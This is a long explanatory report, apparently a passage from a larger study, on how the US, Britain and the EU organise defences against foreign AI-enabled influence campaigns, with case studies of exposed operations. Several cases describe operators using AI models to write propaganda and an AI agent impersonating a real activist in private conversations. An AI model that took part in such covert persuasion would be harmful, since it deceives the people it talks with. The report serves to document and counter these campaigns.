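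GAO identified three areas of possible overlap. Each service has its own offices for cyber budgets, staffing, policy and training. Officials said this was deliberate, because the law requires each service to train and equip its own forces. GAO did not recommend a change.

Training courses were a clearer case of duplication in the strict sense. Every service taught its own course for cyber defense analysts, although the Pentagon had earlier made the Army responsible for a joint curriculum. Nobody in the defense secretary's office was checking whether the services followed it.

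The third area was the department's 23 cybersecurity service providers, teams that monitor networks and handle incidents for different parts of the Pentagon. More than 2,500 contractors may be providing them with the same service. This overlap may waste money, but responsibility is clearer here because one headquarters, the DOD Cyber Defense Command, can give binding orders to everyone who runs or defends the department's networks.

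GAO recommended that the Pentagon assess whether to merge similar courses and whether to combine some of the providers. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations.

The count leaves out cyber posts in units with another main purpose, including more than 3,000 on Navy ships. It also omits some units smaller than a battalion and Special Operations Command's numbers, which are classified. The last omission matters most here because Special Operations Command has at least two organisations that conduct cyber operations and also leads on PSYOP, so it is one of the most likely places for hackers and persuaders to work together.

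All three overlaps concern how cyber forces are run. GAO did not ask whether any of the 434 organisations also tries to persuade people, so the audit cannot establish whether cyber and PSYOP units duplicate each other's persuasion work. There are signs that some of the organisations might do such work. GAO's Army examples include information operations battalions, and in 2021 Army Cyber Command set up an intelligence group to help it "operate, defend, attack, and influence".

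### Influence work in Africa

Of the five reviews, only DoD OIG's *Evaluation of U.S. Africa Command Military Information Support Operations* (2025) looked closely at how a command plans, executes, measures and reports on its messages. Inspectors interviewed staff and examined three message series from fiscal 2024. A series is the full set of products and actions meant to change one audience's behaviour for one purpose. The inspectors finished in July 2025, and the Pentagon released a heavily redacted copy in February 2026.

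The inspectors concluded that Africa Command had planned, conducted and measured its PSYOP as the rules require. They also found a shortcoming, which the Pentagon blacked out. It probably concerns reporting, the one part of the inspectors' task that their favourable conclusion does not cover. In a heading left unredacted, the inspectors warned that future activities "may not be funded or prioritized". That would fit a reporting failure, since the Pentagon directs future money to activities it considers effective.

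The favourable finding is based on only three series, a small sample, and the inspectors checked whether the command measured its results, not whether the messages worked. In a 2021 GAO questionnaire, Africa Command said that a lack of resources limited its ability to measure the effect of its information work. Its measurement may have improved since then, or fairly weak evidence may be enough to satisfy the rules.

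The inspectors also report that Africa Command was still working in 2024 under a standing PSYOP programme that the under secretary for policy had approved in September 2018. A programme sets the audiences, themes, means of distribution and funding for the series within it. The command is supposed to review its programmes every two years. If a programme's terms were broad enough and no review intervened, a unit could start using a chatbot under an approval given before such software was in common use.

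A command can follow its own rules and still leave gaps between its work and another department's. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Combined Joint Task Force—Operation Inherent Resolve’s Military Information Support Operations*, which covers the campaign against the Islamic State, warned that poor coordination with the State Department could lead to inconsistent American messages in Iraq. It recommended that the Defense and State Departments write a joint plan.

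### Which recommendations are still open

| Audit | Recommendations | Pentagon's response | Status at the date shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirschbaum, on information operations | Five | Rejected | Work continuing on at least three, September 2022 |
| DoD OIG, on PSYOP staffing | Two, one of them in three parts | Disputed or accepted in part | Unresolved, March 2024 |
| DoD OIG, on Africa Command | Blacked out | Neither agreed nor disagreed, but offered action | Resolved but open, July 2025 |
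| GAO, on cyber organisations | Two | Accepted | Not yet carried out, September 2025 |

The inspector general calls a recommendation "resolved" when managers have proposed suitable action, and closes it only after checking that they took that action. As of the dates shown, the auditors had not reported any of these recommendations as complete.

The Pentagon accepted the advice to look for savings among its cyber organisations but resisted the advice about leadership and staffing for persuasion. This is partly because an assessment of possible savings threatens nobody's authority, while GAO's 2019 recommendations would have made offices answer for one another's work. The Pentagon has since taken up some of the rejected advice in other forms. By February 2024 the under secretary for policy's staff were writing an implementation plan for the 2023 information strategy, more than four years after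 GAO had criticised the lack of one. The Army's merger of its PSYOP and information operations specialists could also provide the active-duty force for ordinary units that the inspectors wanted it to consider, if the new branch gets posts in those units.

### AI in the audits

None of the five reviews tested a system that writes messages or holds conversations. GAO came closest by asking the 25 organisations which new technologies they saw as threats or opportunities. Several commands hoped AI would speed up decisions or help analyse threats, and Southern Command said it was already very useful for analysing social media. The Air Force worried about better enemy drones and missiles, and the Marine Corps worried about software that sifts public data to find targets. Four organisations mentioned deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and two mentioned bots that spread false information.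 The organisations answered about a year before ChatGPT was released, and the published examples include no warning about software that could befriend and persuade people one at a time.

The auditors anticipated part of the problem when they suggested that Congress ask how well the Pentagon could counter AI used for "psychological or political warfare". In March 2022 they had also found that the department had no guidance clearly defining which components were responsible for what in AI.

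The Pentagon's inspectors completed a classified evaluation of the Tampa web operations centre in June 2023. According to the DoD OIG summary in the Africa Command report, they found that vacant posts had reduced the centre's capacity, and they made ten recommendations about defining internet-based PSYOP and setting standards for it. The Pentagon had apparently been running online persuasion without a satisfactory definition of it. The public audits give no evidence of how well any American unit uses AI systems for persuasion or defends against them, though classified audits may have tested such systems.

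## Which civilian bodies defend the public against foreign AI influence

Defending voters at home is mostly a job for civilian agencies. American forces may not aim influence operations at Americans, and British ministers saw how easily 77th Brigade's pandemic work attracted criticism. Most of what a foreign persona writes would be lawful from a citizen, so defenders must first find out who is behind the account. That takes investigative powers, platform data and knowledge of local elections, all of which soldiers are poorly placed to get. The US Constitution also leaves states to run elections. Federal agencies can only inform, train and support them, as the Office of Senator Warner (2026) reminded the homeland security secretary.

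Armed forces can still act against the operators abroad. The Washington Post reported that Cyber Command cut off internet access at Russia's Internet Research Agency around the 2018 midterms.

### Four American offices

In late 2024, four US federal bodies shared the civilian work of defending the public against foreign AI influence. By the end of August 2025, each had closed or lost most of its share of that work.

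| Body | Its part in the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Tracking and countering propaganda abroad | Mandate expired in December 2024; successor office closed in April 2025 |
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigating covert foreign campaigns in the United States | Disbanded in February 2025 |
| Election security programme, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helping state and local election officials | Halted in February 2025; partly revived in summer 2026 |
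| Foreign Malign Influence Center, Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Bringing together the intelligence agencies' analysis | Core functions moved to other offices from August 2025 |

Congress did not renew the Global Engagement Center's mandate, which ended under President Biden. The State Department then reorganised the center into the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the following April, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. The department still had counter-propaganda work to do, and in 2026 Lawfare remarked sarcastically that it had no office to coordinate it.

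The FBI's task force dated from the first Trump administration (Fortune, 2025). Pam Bondi disbanded it on her first day as attorney general. Her memorandum, reproduced on fara.us, also limited criminal charges under the foreign agents law to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage". That law requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register. An American paid to lend accounts to the 200 personas would now probably face civil enforcement instead of prosecution, unless the work broke another law.

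CISA, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks, had placed election advisers in its ten regional offices. They arranged security tests, emergency exercises and briefings on foreign threats. State officials told OPB (*Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections*, 2025) that the cuts had eliminated both the foreign influence staff and the election security staff.

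CISA also stopped paying for a centre through which election offices shared warnings. The centre is now funded by subscriptions and has members in 44 states. In April 2026 Congress told the department to continue funding it, but by 2 September the centre had received none of the more than $39.6 million that Congress had approved, according to the Office of Senator Padilla (2026). The old monitoring service let every member see patterns of activity across the country, according to a Brennan Center (2026) statement. A county that cannot afford the subscription no longer sees those patterns, and the other members no longer receive its reports.

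Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, moved the core functions of the Foreign Malign Influence Center into two other parts of her office. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* described the center as the last federal body dedicated to tracking state-sponsored interference.

### Free speech, duplication and cost

The government's main argument was about free speech. Rubio said his department's office had "silenced and censored the voices of Americans", The Express Tribune (2025) reported. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025), called the original centre "an un-American assault on free speech". In January 2025 Kristi Noem, then the nominee for homeland security secretary, told senators that CISA had strayed far from its mission by working on misinformation.

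ODNI's *Fact Sheet* makes the most specific accusation, that the Foreign Malign Influence Center's predecessor coordinated with Twitter and other companies on how to respond to a New York Post story about a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. Twitter removed the story in October 2020. Federal prosecutors later used the laptop as evidence in court, so Twitter had suppressed a report based on genuine material. The case is a fair warning about officials who discuss particular posts with platforms. But ODNI presents it as part of a pattern under "the previous administration", although Donald Trump was president at the time.

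*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) was a case about federal pressure on social media companies. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

Critics of the closures reply that the offices were a defence against foreign governments. Issue One, a political reform group, said that stopping foreign disinformation should have bipartisan support and that the State Department closure eroded critical protections. The two sides are partly talking about different activities, because asking a platform to look at a post can lead to the removal of an American's speech, while a public warning does not. Before the 2022 midterms, for example, the FBI and CISA told voters how foreign actors spread false claims, and said they had no information that a cyberattack had prevented any registered voter from casting a ballot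 (CISA, 2022). The government could have banned contact with platforms and kept the warnings, but the closures weakened both.

ODNI's second argument was that the Foreign Malign Influence Center duplicated the work of the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which already monitored foreign influence. That is a reasonable ground for merging analysts. But in the same fact sheet, ODNI gave the counterintelligence centre other priorities, which were security clearances, counterintelligence threats and leaks. It also did not choose a new lead for foreign influence. The Foreign Malign Influence Center had been in charge of that work, so the change risked creating the duplication it was meant to end.

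ODNI expected to save at least $7 million a year from the change, about one percent of the $700 million it expected to save from its whole reorganisation. Rubio put the cost of the State Department's office at more than $50 million a year.

### The November 2026 midterms

The Trump administration began to rebuild CISA's election work less than 100 days before the vote. Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez reported in *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted* that remaining staff became liaisons to state and local officials, but that a CISA official told congressional aides the agency had too few people to provide its normal help. Landers and Adams reported for PBS that a conference call with state officials 85 days before the vote was one of the agency's first broad efforts to reach them.

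CISA published its 13-page cyber plan for the midterms on 24 September, more than a month later than Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised. ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026) reports that the plan covered software flaws, hacked voter databases, insiders and bomb threats. The plan did not mention any specific 2026 threat from Russia, China or Iran.

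State officials disagreed about how much harm the cuts had done. Minnesota's Democratic secretary of state expected to spend about $250,000 on private security testing, and Maine's, Shenna Bellows, also a Democrat, wanted the intelligence briefings back. Three Republican secretaries of state were less concerned. Kris Warner of West Virginia said that some free help had continued throughout and that he had hired a former CISA adviser. Iowa's said his office had learned to run its own exercises. Missouri's trusted the administration to deal with attackers, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*.

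The Republicans' case is good for network security, because a state can buy a test or train its own staff. It is much weaker for foreign influence, because no state can collect intelligence in Moscow or see a campaign spread across 50 states. Election officials of both parties relied on the federal government's national view in 2020, when Iranian operators tried to influence the presidential election. Reports from the states helped federal agencies understand what the Iranians were doing, and CISA rewrote the intelligence so that election offices could act on it. The directors of CISA and national intelligence, both Trump appointees, then announced the campaign together.

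US intelligence agencies were still assessing foreign influence efforts in 2026. In October they sent Congress a classified assessment, which Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, described to reporters on 21 October. According to them, the agencies found that Russia was trying to damage the Democratic Party and voters' confidence, and that China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence efforts. The agencies found no country trying to hack election systems or change votes (Matishak 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). Himes described "a pretty robust influence environment". Both men said their access had improved under Jay Clayton, then director of national intelligence (DiMolfetta 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*).

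The Russian effort used AI. Deepfake celebrities had been urging Americans not to vote for Democrats for weeks, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026). NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), citing researchers and lawmakers who had received briefings, also described fabricated claims about candidates and posts that imitated real news outlets.

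On 16 October the FBI and CISA warned campaigns, officials and voters about AI-written messages designed to steal passwords, a different danger from persuasion, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). Two years earlier the two agencies had warned the public about foreign disinformation directly, and the FBI (2024) had listed fake online personas among the methods. In July a group of House members asked CISA and three other bodies to cooperate on AI risks to the midterms, but their main worry was chatbots that give voters wrong answers (Office of Representative Lawler, 2026).

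Federal help therefore returned mainly for network security, although intelligence officials had warned Congress about persuasion. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) reports CNN's finding that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats are at their weakest since 2016. In 2024 CISA ran a war room on election day, updated reporters every few hours and tried to educate the public about foreign disinformation. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes the New York Times as expecting the agency to be "largely absent" in the midterms.

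No single civilian body handled foreign AI influence in these midterms. Intelligence agencies tracked it and briefed Congress, but the public heard about it mainly from two opposition lawmakers, Himes and Warner, and from researchers and journalists. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) relied on reports from technology companies and independent monitors to describe the foreign campaigns' changing tactics. Himes and Warner may have been accurate, but they belong to the party that Russia was attacking. Voters who distrust Democrats would have had more reason to believe Clayton.

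### Britain after the "hot potato"

In its July 2020 report on Russia, Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, the MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies, called the defence of democratic processes a "hot potato" because no organisation saw itself as having the overall lead. The culture department was responsible for disinformation and the Electoral Commission for the integrity of elections, while the intelligence agencies were very cautious about any role in domestic politics. The committee wanted MI5, the domestic security service, to lead operations and the Home Office to take charge of policy.

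The government instead created a coordinating body, the Defending Democracy Taskforce, which it announced in November 2022. The security minister, who sits in the Home Office, chairs it. The taskforce brings together departments, intelligence agencies and the police, and covers threats to politicians and the electoral system as well as foreign interference. A separate election security unit plans for polling day.

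The British team whose work is closest to AI-enabled persuasion is the National Security Online Information Team, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2019 as the Counter Disinformation Unit and took its current name in 2023. Its analysts study public posts for foreign manipulation and other risks. They may refer a post to the platform, which decides whether it breaks the platform's rules. In a January 2023 report, the campaign group Big Brother Watch accused the unit of collecting lawful criticism of pandemic policy by politicians, academics and journalists. The government said the unit did not monitor individuals. The dispute closely resembles the American one, but British ministers kept the team.

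The National Security Act 2023 also made foreign interference a specific crime in Britain, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A person commits it by engaging in certain conduct, such as misrepresenting their identity, for a foreign power in order to interfere with such things as elections or the exercise of legal rights. Foreign staff who invent 200 British voters to sway an election fit this description well, but the police would find it very hard to arrest people who never leave their own country.

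The foreign interference offence has more practical effect through the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes it a priority offence. Platforms must assess the risk that their services will carry such material and take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It assesses platforms' systems rather than individual posts. A platform needs reasonable grounds to infer that a post is part of an offence before it must treat the post as illegal. A fake persona's post about hospital waiting times gives no sign that a foreign state is behind it, so a well-run campaign may not trigger this duty until someone else has identified the accounts.

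The House of Commons science committee concluded in July 2025 that the Online Safety Act was failing to protect people from misinformation. That month the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by three former MPs that Britain had violated the right to free elections by not properly investigating Russian interference. The judges took account of the new laws and the taskforce. In December 2025 the government asked Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, to review foreign financial interference in politics and report by the end of March 2026. Because the review was about money, it did not decide who should deal with false accounts.

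The 2020 finding is partly out of date, because a minister now chairs a taskforce whose job is to defend democracy. But the taskforce coordinates organisations that keep their own powers, and the government has not publicly given MI5 the operational lead that the committee recommended. If the online team, MI5 and Ofcom each saw part of the 200-persona campaign, the security minister could call them together, but none of the three could direct the others.

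### NATO members and the European Union

NATO members organise the protection of their populations very differently. France set up Viginum in 2021, under the prime minister's national security secretariat, to detect foreign digital interference in public online content. Sweden opened a Psychological Defence Agency in 2022. Both are civilian bodies that study foreign campaigns and publish their findings. Many other members divide the work among intelligence services, interior ministries and election authorities.

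The European Union links some of these bodies through its Rapid Alert System, which has connected contact points in the member states since 2019. Officials in one country can use it to warn the others about a network of false accounts. A unit in the EU's diplomatic service (the EEAS) analyses foreign information manipulation and may publish its findings, but it cannot remove a post, prosecute an operator or instruct a national agency. Twenty-three of NATO's 32 members belong to the EU, while the United States, Britain, Canada and Turkey are among those that do not.

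Other EU institutions have stronger powers. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act if they fail to reduce risks to elections. National governments can jointly impose sanctions through the Council. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to improve cooperation between countries.

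Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how slowly these steps can follow one another. Romanians voted in the first round on 24 November. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence reports about a coordinated TikTok campaign for the first-round winner, Călin Georgescu, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the result. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December. The published reports did not prove that Russia had run the accounts, so the court took the most drastic step available before the public had seen firm evidence of who was responsible. An earlier warning would have let voters judge the campaign for themselves.

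### Who is told first, who may warn and who may act

If a voter realises that a friendly stranger who has messaged her for weeks is one of the 200 personas, what happens next depends on where she lives.

| | Who is told first | Who may warn the public | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, late 2026 | The FBI, through a field office; intelligence agencies for evidence from abroad | The intelligence director, the FBI and CISA; in October, two lawmakers did so | The Justice Department, under narrower charging rules |
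| Britain | The platform or the police; the online information team and MI5 for wider patterns | Ministers, usually on the agencies' advice | Police and prosecutors; Ofcom against platforms |
| EU countries in NATO | A national agency or ministry, then other capitals through the Rapid Alert System | National governments; the EU unit | National courts and prosecutors; the Commission against the largest platforms; the Council through sanctions |

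The United States has the most intelligence about foreign operators but the weakest means of passing it to the public. Its agencies can still legally issue warnings, so a director could give one in 2028 without a new law. Restoring regular warnings would take longer because the specialists have left for technology companies and non-profit groups. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* also describes weaker cooperation with states and industry, just as AI makes deceptive messages cheaper to produce.

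Britain has the clearest criminal offence and a minister answerable for coordination. It is weaker at warning the public during elections, because ministers are also candidates. A security minister who announced during a campaign that foreign personas were helping the opposition would look partisan even if the evidence was sound. Canada reduces this problem by having a panel of senior civil servants decide during elections whether to warn the public.

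The European arrangement spreads warnings between governments more easily than either of the others, and more than one of its institutions can penalise a platform. But a national agency has to notice the campaign first, and a country without an agency like Viginum may have little to put into the alert system.

None of the three gives a public body the routine job of telling this voter that she has been corresponding with software, or of finding the others who have been talking to it. Only the platform has a list of who received the messages.

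## What exposed campaigns show about who runs them and who catches them

Technology companies also find many of the foreign influence campaigns that become public. Ten cases made public between 2013 and 2026 show how often this happens. For each, at least some of the following can be established: who ran it, whether hackers worked in the same organisation, how it used AI, how far it reached, who exposed it and who acted.

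### Russian contractors and a troll farm

The Social Design Agency, the Presidential Administration's contractor, began its Doppelganger campaign of cloned news sites in 2022. German journalists reported part of it that summer. Meta and the research group EU DisinfoLab traced more of it in September. The EU imposed sanctions on the agency in 2023, and the US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's web addresses in 2024.

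The agency kept working. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Doppelganger disappeared from its platforms in late January 2026, came back in March with advertisements about Hungary's election, and returned in May to its usual audiences in France and Germany. Meta says its software usually blocks the advertisements before anyone sees them. The agency also ran smaller campaigns, including one with 21 accounts and Pages and about 1,300 followers.

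ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019, has taken a growing part in this work. One of its networks promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election. Another, run with a Russian public relations firm, placed favourable articles about Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev on American websites while surveying Americans on whether they liked him. The survey was step five of the persona campaign, measuring the result, and required no hacking.

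CopyCop is a network of fake local news sites. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs it with support from a Moscow institute, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and from the GRU, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Dougan's GRU contact was from Unit 29155, whose officers American prosecutors had charged over the January 2022 attack on Ukraine. Researchers at Clemson University were the first to find the network. Dougan has said he owns the sites but denied that they belong to a Russian operation (Recorded Future, 2024).

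CopyCop opened more than 300 sites in the first nine months of 2025. It very likely writes its articles with its own altered copies of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download, so it has no account for an AI company to close. Recorded Future gives no figure for CopyCop's total audience, but found that the network's made-up stories regularly attract real readers and have entered mainstream political debate. Most of the sites do little. Of 35 aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or appeared on social media.

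Another Russian operation invented a think tank. The "International Burke Institute" listed an address in Israel, named Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts, and published an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. People in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute and replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

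OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to Meta, which removed 24 more accounts and Pages. The operation spent $6,400 on advertisements and had about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram. Its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each. Neither company named the organisation behind the operation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the American government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that the infrastructure matters more than the small audience. The operation's list of supposed experts included the Council's own staff.

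The Internet Research Agency, Yevgeny Prigozhin's company in St Petersburg, is the only one of the ten operators that a military command is known to have attacked. Russian journalists had exposed its office by 2013, and Facebook later estimated that its posts might have reached 126 million Americans. Cyber Command blocked the agency's internet access on the day of the 2018 midterm elections and for about a day afterwards, according to the Washington Post. The block did not remove the agency's accounts or identify false posts for Americans. The agency closed in 2023, but in 2026 Meta removed a network with about 64,600 followers that it traced to Russians, some of whom it had earlier suspected of ties to the agency.

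### Chinese police officers and a data company

In 2019 Graphika, an American company that maps online networks, named a large set of pro-Beijing accounts Spamouflage. In April 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, alleging that they belonged to a "912 Special Project Working Group" that used thousands of false personas to harass dissidents abroad and spread propaganda. Prosecutors did not use the name Spamouflage, but researchers have since matched the group's accounts to the network.

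Four months later Meta removed thousands of accounts that it linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Calma's *Facebook cracks down on global disinformation campaign*. Meta counted about 560,000 followers of the network's Pages. That figure greatly overstates the network's influence, because the operators had apparently bought many Pages whose existing followers were in countries they were not trying to persuade. The network has used AI to generate news presenters and text.

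The ministry also hires hackers. In March 2025 prosecutors charged two of its officers along with employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. Leaked i-Soon documents had already shown that the company sold the police a system for steering discussion on Twitter. i-Soon therefore supplied both hacking and persuasion tools, although nobody has shown that it worked on Spamouflage.

GoLaxy is a Beijing data company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee obtained 399 pages of its internal documents and described them in the New York Times in August 2025. The company had collected profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. It had built a system that uses AI to study individuals and write messages to suit them, and it named Chinese security bodies among its clients. GoLaxy denied building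 such a system or doing any work on elections.

The GoLaxy documents are good evidence of what the company offered Chinese officials but weak evidence of what it did, because a company seeking contracts has a strong incentive to exaggerate and the researchers found no campaign against Americans. Still, the system they describe is the closest Chinese equivalent to the 200 personas, and a company designed it rather than the Cyberspace Force.

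In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had found a Chinese state campaign in progress. These "Cyber Special Operations" tried to silence critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. The methods included using thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the operator used more than one company's AI. OpenAI's records therefore covered only part of the work.

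### American, British and French accounts

American forces have run false accounts too. In the summer of 2022 Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts and gave the data to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Some of the accounts had AI-generated faces, and they promoted pro-Western views in Central Asia and the Middle East. The average tweet received 0.49 likes, and only 19 percent of the accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Meta later attributed its set to people associated with the US military. The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had ordered a review and was looking at Central Command's activities, among others.

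In June 2024, Reuters reported a more damaging operation. From the spring of 2020 until mid-2021, the American military used at least 300 false accounts to tell Filipinos that China's Sinovac vaccine and other Chinese medical aid were worthless or dangerous, when the Philippines had few vaccines of any kind. Psychological operations staff in Tampa, Florida, ran the campaign with a contractor, General Dynamics IT. Reuters traced the campaign's authority partly to a secret 2019 order from the defense secretary that let commanders bypass the State Department, and partly to Section 1631, which Congress passed that year.

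Facebook had warned the Pentagon about the accounts in 2020. The military kept some of them going, and X (formerly Twitter) removed the remaining accounts only after Reuters asked about them. Reuters found no use of generative AI and did not measure the effect on vaccination. A Pentagon audit criticised the contractor for poorly hiding the accounts' origin. In February 2024 the same contractor won a $493 million contract for further influence work.

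The closest example to a British case is in the 2022 data, where Twitter listed both Great Britain and the United States as the accounts' likely countries of origin. Nobody has publicly identified a British unit. The evidence is firmer for France, another NATO member. In December 2020 Facebook removed about 100 accounts, Pages and groups that it linked to people associated with the French military. These people had posed as locals in the Central African Republic and Mali and argued with Russian false accounts, which Facebook removed on the same day. No company has publicly traced a network of false accounts to a NATO headquarters.

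### Campaigns that AI companies found

An AI company sees a campaign while its operators are still planning and writing, whereas a platform usually sees only the finished posts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence campaigns that used Claude models and that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (a single community on a single platform) to 6. One campaign scored 1, three scored 2, three scored 3, and one scored 4.

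The campaign that scored four depended on Radio Lengo Songo, which Wagner set up in 2017. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to write scripts for the station. Anthropic linked this person to Politology, an influence group that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023. Russian state media also used Claude for articles and broadcast captions. Across all nine cases, established broadcasters reached the most real people, while networks of false accounts reached few.

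Two campaigns were commercial. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites, with 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites took opposite political sides for different audiences, which suggests that customers determined the content. Anthropic also linked a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia to an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, which controlled about a thousand fake accounts and sought a contract with the national communications regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that the company won the contract.

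Only one of the nine resembles step four of the persona campaign, in which software holds conversations with individuals. People working for media outlets of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had an AI agent imitate a real activist. The agent analyzed about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts and then discussed politics with the activist's contacts inside Iran. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know that AI was involved. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people. An exile group without a state's resources had reached the stage that Special Operations Command listed in 2025 as something it wanted.

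*AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), ChinaTechNews's report on a New York Times investigation, describes groups linked to China, Iran and Israel that went further with automation, letting AI agents create accounts, post and coordinate with little human input. According to the article, the Iranian and Chinese operators used open-source models, which run without the developer's supervision, so journalists had to find the operators by other means.

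Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that people from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used Google's Gemini model for research, writing and translation, but that Google's analysts had not found the resulting material in circulation. The analysts concluded in May 2026 that none of these attempts had given influence campaigns a breakthrough. Meta said later that year that every network in its latest report had used generative AI in some way. Both findings can be true, because every campaign can use a tool without any of them becoming much more persuasive.

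### Who did the work

| Campaign | Who ran it | Hackers in the same organisation? | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | Prigozhin's private company | None known | None reported in 2018 |
| Doppelganger | Social Design Agency and other contractors, for the Presidential Administration | None known | Text and images |
| CopyCop | Dougan and a Moscow institute, with GRU support | Only in the GRU, the sponsor | Articles and fake videos |
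| Burke Institute | Unnamed people in Russia | Not known | Posts, replies, invented analysts |
| Spamouflage | Officers of the Ministry of Public Security | The ministry hires hackers separately | Presenters and text |
| GoLaxy's system | A data company offering services to the state | None in the published documents | Profiles and tailored messages |
| American accounts removed in 2022 | People associated with the US military | None reported | Profile photographs |
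| Philippine vaccine campaign | PSYOP staff and General Dynamics IT | None reported | None reported |
| LKM's news sites | An advertising agency, for unknown clients | None reported | Articles |
| Imitation of an Iranian activist | Staff of an exile group's media | None reported | Conversations, profiles, videos |

Private companies or individuals outside government did much or all of the work in six of the ten cases. The Social Design Agency, GoLaxy, General Dynamics IT and LKM were established businesses that did the work for clients or offered it for sale. The other two cases fit more loosely. The Internet Research Agency's owner paid for it himself while seeking the Kremlin's favour, and Dougan received GRU money but is not known to have held an ordinary contract. Police officers ran Spamouflage, and the exile group used its own staff. The record does not show whether outsiders did much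 of the work for the Burke Institute or the 2022 American accounts.

OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a campaign aimed at Africa and Britain that looked like the work of a Russian marketing company. Meta believes that an Israeli network of more than 1,200 accounts, with about 248,000 Instagram followers, worked for several clients. Apart from the Russian contractors, Meta described nine networks in 2026 and attributed none of them to a named government body. It usually linked them to "individuals" or "actors" in a country.

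Contractors complicate the question of who is responsible. A commander who approves a PSYOP series answers for its content, but a contractor's staff may write the words and its software may choose among them. The audit of the Philippine campaign criticised how the contractor concealed the campaign, but the military had decided to frighten people away from a vaccine. AI is likely to strengthen the contractor's position, because the company that owns the software knows best what the software has told people.

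There is no proof in any of the ten cases that hackers and persuaders worked in one team. CopyCop comes closest, because its sponsor has its own hackers. Most of these campaigns stole nothing, so a cyber command that waited for a break-in would have had no reason to look at them.

Some campaigns combine espionage with influence work, and the GRU's work against the Democratic Party in 2016 is the best known. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), by two Google analysts, describes such hybrids as less frequent but critical to Russian influence work. In 2022 a group known as COLDRIVER published material stolen from its espionage targets to try to deepen divisions in British politics. Reuters reported on the leak site, and Google confirmed the link to Russia. The British government later attributed the group to one of the FSB's centres, so the same organisation stole the emails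 and published them. It tried to persuade people by posting stolen emails on a website, which is much simpler than holding conversations with voters.

### Who found the campaigns, and who acted

| Campaign | Measured reach | First exposed by | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | Up to 126 million Facebook users | Russian journalists | Platforms, prosecutors, Cyber Command |
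| Doppelganger | About 1,300 followers for one 2026 network | German journalists, then Meta and EU DisinfoLab | Meta, the EU, US agencies |
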